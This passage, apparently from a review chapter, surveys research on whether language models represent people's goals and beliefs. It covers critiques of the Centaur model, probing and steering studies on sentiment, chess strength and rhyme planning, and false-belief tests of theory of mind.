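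The horizon task did involve human data. People explore more when they have six free choices ahead of them than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. They then choose the better machine more often as the session goes on. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its simulated sessions showed neither the effect of the horizon nor a comparable improvement. This doesn't directly contradict Binz and colleagues, who compared average rewards and a general measure of exploration. A simulation can match people's average reward while exploring at the wrong times. The timing matters more for the claim about simulation, because the task was designed to measure how exploration depends on the horizon.

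The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants must discover an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and adjust when it changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a specialised model did. When it performed the task itself, it made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

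These results fit the idea that Centaur relies too heavily on past choices, although a poor simulation could have other causes. They do not show that Centaur has no information about the task, since a model can use payouts enough to improve its predictions but not enough to simulate a session on its own.

### Prediction without a theory

Other critics argue that even a perfect simulator would leave the main question in psychology open. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes Psych-101 as a resource but makes three objections. The first is that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theories. The second is that Centaur lacks basic limits of the human mind, so it behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. The third is that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it.

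Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop the last two points in *Not Even Wrong*. A serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur rules out no such results, because the same training method could fit them as easily as real data. Orr and colleagues therefore call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that nobody has given human participants the text version of the experiments, so Centaur and the people it predicts have not faced quite the same task.

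This objection is about what psychologists can learn from Centaur, not what Centaur has learned. A network trained on data from people who could not exist could in principle represent their goals, just as a network trained on planetary orbits could represent either ellipses or forces.

Live Science asked Centaur's creators about the Zhejiang study but had received no response when it published its article. The closest thing to a reply was *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). Jagadish and two co-authors had helped to create Centaur, and Strittmatter had worked with Musslick on the critical study. The group accepts that Centaur diverges from people in places, and asked whether theories developed entirely on its simulated choices would still apply to people.

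In one study, an automated procedure had AI agents propose theories of how people choose, design experiments to decide between them, and rewrite whichever theory did worse. Centaur took the place of human participants, choosing between pairs of products described by up to five ratings of differing reliability. After 25 rounds, two theories remained. On ten experiments with people, their mean squared errors in predicting how often people chose each product were 0.021 and 0.034. Two well-known rules of thumb had much larger errors: 0.110 for choosing the product favoured by the most reliable rating on which the two differ, and 0.161 for choosing the product that wins on more ratings. When the same procedure used human participants, it produced theories with an error of 0.018, but it had derived those theories from the same ten experiments.

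This is good evidence that Centaur's choices depend on the content of a task in some of the ways that people's do. Each trial was independent and gave no feedback, so a habit of repeating the last choice is very unlikely to have led to the successful theories. The AI agents may have contributed to the success, since they could draw on the psychological literature and built both theories from familiar parts. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when an experiment differs too much from Centaur's training data or when the competing theories make similar predictions.

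### One fine-tuned model

Centaur's failures do not show what language models in general can do. It was fine-tuned only to predict the next choice in real sessions, where earlier choices often predict later ones well, so fine-tuning may have strengthened the shortcut that its critics found. Ordinary Llama adapted better to the swapped machines, which is consistent with this. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the Zhejiang study had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider research programme, since it covered only four tasks and Centaur did best with its full prompt.

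Among other models trained on Psych-101, performance also varies with size, but mainly on new tasks. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion weights could match Centaur on held-out participants if fine-tuning adjusted enough additional weights. On eighteen experiments from outside the collection, larger models did clearly better, with no sign of the improvement levelling off. Yet only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on these experiments, although all fourteen had beaten it on Psych-101. Much of what the smaller models gained from training on ten million choices therefore applied only to the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

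## Product reviews, chess games and rhymes

Most tests of Centaur compared its predictions under different prompts, which gives only indirect evidence about its internal states. Other researchers have looked inside networks for states that represent something about the writer or the aim of the text. Three well-known studies looked for representations of a reviewer's opinion of a product, a chess player's strength, and the word that would end a line of verse.

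### One unit for praise and complaint

Six years before Ilya Sutskever argued that good enough prediction implies understanding, he and two colleagues at OpenAI found that a network could learn something about writers from prediction alone. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a recurrent network that read 82 million Amazon reviews one byte at a time and learned to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character. Its hidden state was 4,096 numbers, called units. The training used no labels for praise or complaint.

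The researchers then fitted linear probes to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with a penalty that discourages a probe from using many units. One unit carried nearly all the relevant information. A single cut-off on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. At +1 it produced "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 "A waste of time and money." Their control was incomplete, since some reviews written at −1 contained praise. They suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

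Recalling Amazon reviews would not help much with film reviews from another site, so the network had learned something general. It is less clear whether the unit represents anything the reviewer intended. A reviewer's verdict, aim and tone usually agree, but they can differ. "The colours are gorgeous, and my daughter adored it for the two days before it broke" sounds cheerful until the last word, although the verdict is bad and the aim may be to warn other buyers. Once a review has made a negative verdict clear, a unit that tracks the verdict should stay negative through a later compliment, whereas one that tracks tone should change with each phrase.

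The available evidence fits tone better than verdict. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as an estimate of the review's local sentiment, and they think the network did worse on whole documents than on sentences because it concentrated on the last few sentences. Counting phrases also worked about as well as the network, so the network's accuracy is little evidence that it represented a verdict. On IMDB, a classifier that used sequences of up to three words reached 91.87%. On Yelp reviews of businesses, one that used the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words scored 95.64%, compared with the network's 95.22%.

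Andreas's reading of the unit as a simple intention is possible, but a representation of tone would explain the same results, including those of the intervention. The intervention shows that the network used the unit to choose words. However, the researchers held the unit at the same value for every byte, which partly explains why the generated reviews kept a consistent attitude. A more informative experiment would leave the unit alone, insert a compliment into a scathing review and check whether the network returned to complaining.

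### The strength of a chess player

Chess records can come with a more exact fact about the people who produced them, their Elo ratings. On the website Lichess, a player's rating rises when they beat other rated players and falls when they lose. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models did not receive the rules or the ratings. The larger one, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data, so recall cannot explain the legal moves that followed.

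As in the Othello studies, linear probes could recover the board from the network's activations, identifying the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% when the network had random weights. Karvonen then took a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the written record. Before this edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. Afterwards, 92.0% were legal. Human games had given poor results with Othello, but Karvonen had about 120 times as many games, so human data is evidently not an obstacle in itself.

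Unlike the position of a piece, a player's strength is not revealed by any single move. A beginner and a grandmaster may both open by advancing the king's pawn. Suppose strong players find the best move 60% of the time and weak players 40%. Each best move multiplies the odds that the player is strong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every other move divides them by 1.5. Over 30 moves, a typical strong player finds 18 best moves and misses 12, which multiplies the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11. A predictor therefore has to combine evidence from the whole game, much as a reader of the toy encyclopedia infers the author from several statements.

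Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the network with random weights. To change the represented strength, he averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and from 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference between the averages is a vector v, and the intervention replaces the activations x with

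x′ = x + αv,

where a positive α should make the network play better and a negative α worse. He had the network play 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest level. Draws count as half a win:

| Start of the game | No intervention | Strength raised | Strength lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

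The lower scores are weak evidence on their own, since almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although Karvonen did check that over 98% of its moves remained legal. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much stronger evidence, because random damage is unlikely to make a network play better chess. He suggests that the network predicted weak moves after a random opening because such openings resemble the games of weak players. His strength probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 of these games as played by weak players. The network could evidently play better than it did, and the added vector restored part of that ability.

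Still, strong and weak players usually both want to win, so their ratings measure how well they pursue that goal, not which goal they have. A grandmaster who loses on purpose has a different goal from one who plays to win, but the record of the game may look like a beginner's. The random openings show that the probe's answer implies little about a person, because a random procedure with no rating and no wish to win made those moves. The vector may therefore represent the quality of play so far, which is a good clue to a player's ability but doesn't show whether poor moves came from inability or a wish to lose.

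### A rhyme chosen before the line

A planned rhyme is closer to a goal, because a poet who has chosen the last word of a line has to find words that lead up to it. A model could instead improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, and still produce the same couplet.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chatbot that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhymes. The researchers expected to find that it improvises. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

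To trace the computation, the researchers used a second network that approximates part of Claude's processing with 30 million features. Each feature is a quantity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then calculated a graph of which features had raised the activity of others. Because the graph describes the approximation, they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing activations in Claude itself.

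The graph suggested that Claude had candidates for the last word before it wrote the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" were active and had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing or replacing these features had a strong effect on the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the last word changed only if they did so at the line-break token.

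The most important evidence for planning concerns the words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features also activated features that prepare for comparisons, and these helped to produce "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the whole construction changed. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. If the model were improvising, and chose the last word only when it got there, suppressing "rabbit" should not have changed the middle of the line.

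In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon and its gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the injected word had more influence than the rhyme scheme. One example given as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the injected feature represents a meaning as well as a word.

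The 70% figure measures how often Claude writes towards a word that someone else has inserted, not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features failed to capture some plans, or Claude sometimes improvises. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a survey, and estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

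### Attempts to find the same plan in open models

Outside researchers cannot repeat this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. They have run related experiments on open models, where the results depend on what counts as planning.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some were base models, so any planning found in those cannot come from post-training. The researchers subtracted the average activations for first lines with one rhyme from the average for first lines with another, then added the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. The second lines usually took on the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, and the words before the rhyme changed too. For instance, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light"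 when steered towards words like "night". The researchers conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with a billion weights.

This conclusion goes further than the steering results support. Intervening usually worked best at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing that word's representation may simply change the information the model later uses to choose a rhyme, and a model that improvised its rhymes without planning ahead would use that information too.

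Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished these possibilities by location. They replaced the activations at one token with those from a similar prompt that had a different rhyme, such as "fear" in place of "fright". If a model looks back at the old rhyme word, replacing the activations there should change the new rhyme. If it has already passed the information on to the line break, replacing them at the line break should work. For the largest model in each family, the new rhyme appeared at these rates:

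| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui tested fourteen models and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are imprecise, but the contrast between the models is too large for this to explain. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the information at the line break could be just the required sound, which restricts the last word but doesn't give the model a specific word to write towards.

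Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights also look back to find a rhyme. Features that signal the approaching end of a line become active in the second line and direct the model's attention to the end of the first, where it retrieves the rhyming sound before picking a word. When the researchers changed the sound features, the larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming success rate of about 60%. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. With the sound features still changed, the model found the new rhyme equally often after the original words and after the altered ones.

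Maar and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what remained. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. This test can detect weaker effects, because the words in the middle of the line are the only clue to the rhyme. However, a model that improvised, ending its line as soon as a rhyming word happened to fit, would also pass.

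Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The 14-billion-weight model usually chose "an" when "an" was correct, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing them made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely where a model had failed to choose it. The planned word therefore influenced the choice of article, but it was only one token ahead.

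In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the line break in four still smaller open models, with at most 2.6 billion weights. In one of them, a word injected at the line break became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases but did not affect the rhyme at the end. In case he had chosen features badly, he also replaced the entire state at the line break with the state from a poem with another rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin calls his findings a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger.

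Training on text prediction may do little to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model doesn't have to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, which may encourage planning more. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so we can't tell from the results on its couplets what prediction training alone would have produced.

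### Information that a model never uses

The rhyme experiments also illustrate a general weakness of probes, which can read information from activations that the model does not rely on. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes worked much better than probes on the first word of the new line. Yet in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activations at the line break hardly ever changed the rhyme. Attention had copied the information there from the previous word, and the models relied on the original.

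Hanna and Ameisen give a simpler reason to distrust successful probes. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict numbers far ahead even though the model doesn't need to plan them.

A probe can also learn the answers itself. Suppose researchers collect sentences about 200 travellers, each of whom always wants the same thing, and train a probe to read the traveller's wish from a model's activations. The probe might learn that sentences with "Marta" in them belong under "sea", without the model representing any wish. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. For the travellers it would go as follows:

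1. Give each name a label, "sea" or "mountains", by tossing a coin.
2. Label every sentence according to the name in it, so that "Marta" always gets the same arbitrary label.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

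If the probe scores 95% on the travellers' real wishes and 90% on the arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its success may come entirely from recognising names. If it scores 55% on the arbitrary labels, memorising names is a much less likely explanation. In tests on parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes that were more complex but similarly accurate.

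*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be too unlike real language for a good comparison, because the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised. A probe on wishes would also have to work for travellers with new names. A probe can partly reconstruct a chess board even from the activations of an untrained network, so Karvonen's comparison with a network of random weights shows how much of a probe's accuracy depends on the network's training. Neither comparison shows whether a network uses the information, and testing that requires an intervention.

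### States that no text would produce

Interventions have their own weakness, because they may put a network into a state that no real text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often do this, and notes that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by up to 15. Such states can be harmless, but they can also make the network respond through connections it does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a demonstration that an intervention can succeed through an otherwise dormant pathway, and a dispute about how common this is. An altered activation could therefore have the predicted effect even if the network never uses it that way on ordinary text.

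Suppose that one number in a network's activations has the same value for every possible text, and that raising it makes the network write about the sea. The number cannot represent Marta's wish, because it is the same whether she longs for the sea or is sick of it, but researchers who raised it might think they had found her wish. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes this point in general terms. Swapping the number between two real texts would expose the error, because the swap would change nothing.

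Researchers can also measure how far an intervention takes a network from its usual states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the overall size of a model's activations before and after each intervention. The ratio stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, while the ratio between pairs of unaltered activations usually lay between 0.90 and 1.11. A normal size is some evidence that the network is in a usual state, but doesn't guarantee it. For instance, when Karvonen removed a pawn from a model's representation of the board, the other pawns became less distinct, which could explain some of the moves that were still illegal.

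The form of an effect can also help rule out an artefact. If the injected feature for "green" simply pushed Claude to write "green", the word should have appeared immediately, as the injected words did in Jacopin's small models. Instead, Claude wrote a line that led up to "green" and ended with it. A simple push towards the word would be unlikely to produce this, although Claude might handle an injected word differently from one it has selected itself.

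### What would mark a goal

A representation that passes these tests may still represent something other than a goal. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if representing it causes the model both to write that word later and to write earlier words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but this meets the second condition only if representing "Austin" helps to produce "is". Most models would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

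These conditions suit a single word. For a person's goal, three marks are more useful:

- The state persists. If Marta wants to see the sea, the model should still represent her wish after a paragraph about the weather.
- It selects different means when circumstances change. If the coast bus is full, the same state should make a train to the coast or a later bus more probable.
- It governs later text. Changing the state should change what Marta does in the rest of the story, and not only the next word.

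The second mark best distinguishes a goal from other latent variables. The language of a text also persists and affects everything that follows, but keeping a text in French doesn't require overcoming obstacles. A chess player's strength also persists and affects every later move, but it doesn't determine what the player is trying to achieve. To find a represented goal in chess, researchers would need to compare players of equal strength with different aims, such as one who must win and another who needs only a draw. The represented aim should then favour risky attacks in one position and quiet moves in another, depending on which serves it.

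There is no clear evidence that the sentiment unit's state persists or that it leads the model to use different means to the same end. The evidence is better for the taxi model trained on random walks, because its represented destination lasts for the whole route and guides new turns after a forced detour. The three marks show whether a state works like a goal, not whether the model had to infer it, and the taxi model did not have to infer its destination.

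The planned rhyme has all three marks to some degree. The "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, but later tokens could still draw on them, so their influence lasted for a line. Injecting "green" led to a meadow in one poem and to shelves of "vibrant and green" stories in another, so the model reached the same target by different means in different poems. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether the model would find another route to "rabbit" if they replaced a word in the middle of the line so that its usual route no longer made sense. Even then, the target would be one word at the end of one line, which would not show why someone would write a poem about a hungry man and a carrot.

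The same kind of experiment would work for Marta. Researchers could find a state that differs between stories in which she longs for the sea and stories in which she is sick of it, then swap it between the two stories in each pair. In one pair both buses are running, in another the coast bus has broken down, and in a third a friend offers her a lift. If the swap changed her destination every time, whatever transport was available, an association between "sea" and "coast bus" could not explain the result. The stories would also have to make her beliefs clear, because a woman who wants to see the sea will board the mountain bus if somebody has switched the signs.

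## Stories about what a character falsely believes

If somebody switches the signs on the two buses without Marta noticing, a predictor given her wish and each bus's real destination, but not her beliefs, will get her choice wrong. Psychologists use mistaken beliefs like hers in false-belief tasks, where the facts alone give the wrong answer about what a person thinks or will do.

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket because she still believes the marble is there. Children become able to pass such tests between about four and six years of age, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most work on theory of mind in machines had used these tests.

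### A bag with the wrong label

Another version uses misleading packaging. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. A language model must then complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". In an altered version, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn.

Four ways of predicting the next word give different pairs of answers:

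- Reading off the facts gives "popcorn" for both stories.
- Recall gives "chocolate" for both. In published versions of the task the person believes the packaging, and the altered story differs from them in little more than one sentence.
- A keyword rule that repeats whatever the label says also gives "chocolate" for both.
- A belief tracker, which updates Sam's belief according to what she sees and reads, gives "chocolate" for the opaque bag and "popcorn" for the transparent one.

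A model's answers are therefore evidence for a belief tracker over the other three only if it gets both stories right. Even then, a slightly better keyword rule would also get both right if it named the real contents whenever the word "transparent" appeared.

### Successes and small alterations

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, which he compared with the performance of children aged three and a half, and the January 2022 version solved 70%, which he compared with that of six-year-olds. On the popcorn story, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the text added that Sam opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100%.

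The reply came within weeks. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe the label. He used two of Kosinski's prompts, one about her belief and one that says she is delighted to have found the bag and "loves eating". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" these probabilities:

| Change to the story | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
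|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

The Sam who cannot read is the weakest case, because she has no grounds for believing anything about the contents, yet the model still has to give an answer. The other cases are hard to reconcile with the model reliably tracking beliefs, and so is an accident that Ullman describes. He first reported that GPT-3.5 also preferred "chocolate" for the second prompt with the transparent bag, but later found that a stray double space in his text had raised the probability of "chocolate" to 53%.

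One of his altered stories can be answered without knowing anything about plastic or labels. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. Then both men return. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself. The wording was slightly misleading, since it said that neither man knew what had happened while he was away. But this is the error we would expect from a model that had learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

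Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests it has memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used much stricter scoring. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each task had one scenario in which a character holds a false belief, three closely matched scenarios in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so a predictor that always answered according to the facts would be right in the six true-belief scenarios but solve no tasks. Older models solved none of the tasks, one model from November 2022 and another from March 2023 each solved 20%, and the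 June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

These controls exclude the simplest rules but not every learned association. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further tests of associative learning, a standard alternative explanation in animal research.

### When people fail too

Ullman assumed that people would find his alterations trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). People, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B were all nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones that the models could not have recalled. The GPT models again did poorly on the alterations, but the 757 people in this part of the study also failed on half of them.

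People's own errors weaken the evidence from a model's mistakes. Suppose the label rule gives the wrong answer about the transparent bag 95% of the time. If people who track beliefs were wrong only 5% of the time, a model's wrong answer would favour the label rule over a human-like belief tracker by 19 to 1. If people were wrong 40% of the time, the ratio would be only 2.4 to 1. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) notes that models did significantly worse than people on these items, so the ratio stays above 1.

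Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons why somebody with a sound grasp of beliefs might still fail. The altered stories are more complex and require knowledge about materials. The wording can also mislead, since readers assume that a narrator mentions things for a reason. If the text says that Sam reads the label, the label seems to matter, even though anyone watching the scene would see at once that it doesn't. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5 was especially likely to say "chocolate" when Sam read the label at the end of the story. Memory matters too, as *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* found in a study of reading comprehension rather than beliefs. People did reasonably well on a deliberately difficult task while they could reread the text, but they did worse than a range of language models when the researchers made rereading harder.

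Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model that fails in this way could still be able to track beliefs but have the wrong information about what Sam has seen.

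Researchers can distinguish a shortcut from a limited belief tracker by the pattern of errors across several versions. Four predictors would answer as follows:

| Version of the story | Label rule | "Transparent" rule | Tracker that misses the inference from transparency | Full belief tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| Transparent bag | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn |
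| Transparent bag, and Sam recognises the popcorn | chocolate | popcorn | popcorn | popcorn |
| Transparent bag in total darkness, with a label that Sam reads by touch | chocolate | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |

More generally, a model with a limited ability to track beliefs should make fewer errors when the story spells out the missing step, and more when there are more characters to follow. If a model relies on a shortcut, its errors should depend on details that don't affect what any character knows. GPT-3.5's answers changed with a double space, and it was wrong about Mark, even though working out his belief requires no inference about perception. Its errors therefore look more like those of a shortcut, although Pi and colleagues' explanation may account for some of them.

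Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Strachan and colleagues also used stories in which somebody makes a tactless remark, such as calling a friend's curtains horrible without knowing that they are new. The key question is whether the speaker knew, and the right answer is always no. LLaMA2-70B did better than people, but follow-up tests suggested that it may simply have been biased towards saying that characters don't know things. GPT-4 did worse than people, mostly because it replied that there wasn't enough information to tell. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

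### Newer models and newly written stories

All these scores come from models from 2020 to 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Repeating the old tests on newer models would be weak evidence of whether they understand, because Ullman's stories have been public since February 2023 and a later model may have learned the answers. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They compare it to adding each failed multiplication to a look-up table, which raises the machine's score without teaching it to multiply. They recommend open models, whose weights do not change after release.

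In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen open models on new stories about two people who each fill a container. In one condition, the characters know only about their own actions. In the other, the story also states who can see whom.

| Model | Characters know only their own actions | Story states who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 53% | 39% |
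| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 81% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights, base model | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights, after post-training | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights, after post-training | 95% | 92% |

The Gemma and OLMo models, released in 2025, did worse than two older models, so newer models do not always do better. Post-training helped Qwen considerably when visibility mattered. It may have improved belief tracking, or only made the model better at following the instructions at the top of each prompt.

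GPT-5, a newer proprietary model, made no errors on the reading task in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*. It can evidently handle some deliberately awkward text, but neither this test nor the one by Prakash and colleagues used Ullman's alterations, so neither shows whether current models still confuse Mark with John.

### From a belief to an action

An agent model should combine a character's belief with the character's wish to predict an action. If a person's evidence is e, wish is d and possible beliefs are b, the probability of an action is

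P(action | e, d) = Σ_b P(b | e) × P(action | b, d).

BigToM, a set of stories that a language model wrote from a fixed causal plan, tests the two steps separately. In one story, Noor wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk and fills a jug with it. A co-worker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. One question asks what she believes is in the jug, another what she will do next. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, report these scores:

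| Model | Belief, when it is false | Action, when the belief is false | Action, when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 19% | 97% |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 36% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% | 98% |

GPT-4 was right about false beliefs 98% of the time. If it had predicted actions from those beliefs as reliably as it did from true beliefs, it should have been right about the actions about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), but it was right only 81% of the time. GPT-3.5 mostly predicted what Noor would do if she knew about the swap, as would a predictor that used only the facts of the story. Both models could therefore state what a character believed without always using that belief to predict what the character would do.

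GPT-3.5's answers about the cat also leaned towards the facts. It gave "basket" a probability close to 100% as the place where Mark *thinks* the cat is, but when the prompt was about where he will *look*, the probability of "basket" fell to 54% and that of "box" rose to 43%. In this case, answering from the facts happened to give the right answer. The model may lean towards the facts because people in ordinary text usually look for things where those things are.

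A third kind of question instead requires the model to infer what a character believes from what she does. GPT-4 was right only 53% of the time when the belief was false. This task is more like inferring an unstated aim from behaviour than the ordinary false-belief task is, where the story states what each person saw.

### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models partly because they use the term for different things. Some ask whether a model infers the same mental states from observed actions as people do, and others ask whether it infers them by the same computation. Most positive claims rest on matching answers, while most negative claims rest on stories that researchers altered to expose a difference in computation, so both kinds of claim can be true.

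Psychologists sometimes test self-recognition by putting a red dot on a participant's forehead and seeing whether they recognise themselves in a mirror. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for children. Ullman had made the same reply to Kosinski, who argued that either language models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it.

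Hu and colleagues prefer to test whether a model uses the same computation as people (f′ = f). They cite theories that people infer others' goals and beliefs from their actions by assuming that others plan sensibly. But this test is too strict for deciding whether a model represents people's beliefs, because a model could track beliefs by a method that people don't use. Similarly, one network learned a general procedure for addition that rotates points on a circle, though people don't add that way.

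### What is in the jug, and what Noor believes is in it

To track a false belief, a model needs to distinguish an object's real state from a character's view of it. Representations of the real state have been easier to find. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) examined texts about beakers whose contents changed and texts from a text-based game. Linear probes on a model's activations recovered the objects' final states. The researchers compared the probes with two simple rules, one that always named an object's most common final state and one that assumed its state never changed, and concluded that the activations encode how states change. Such a representation would place the cat in the box, but a model with nothing else would wrongly predict that John looks there.

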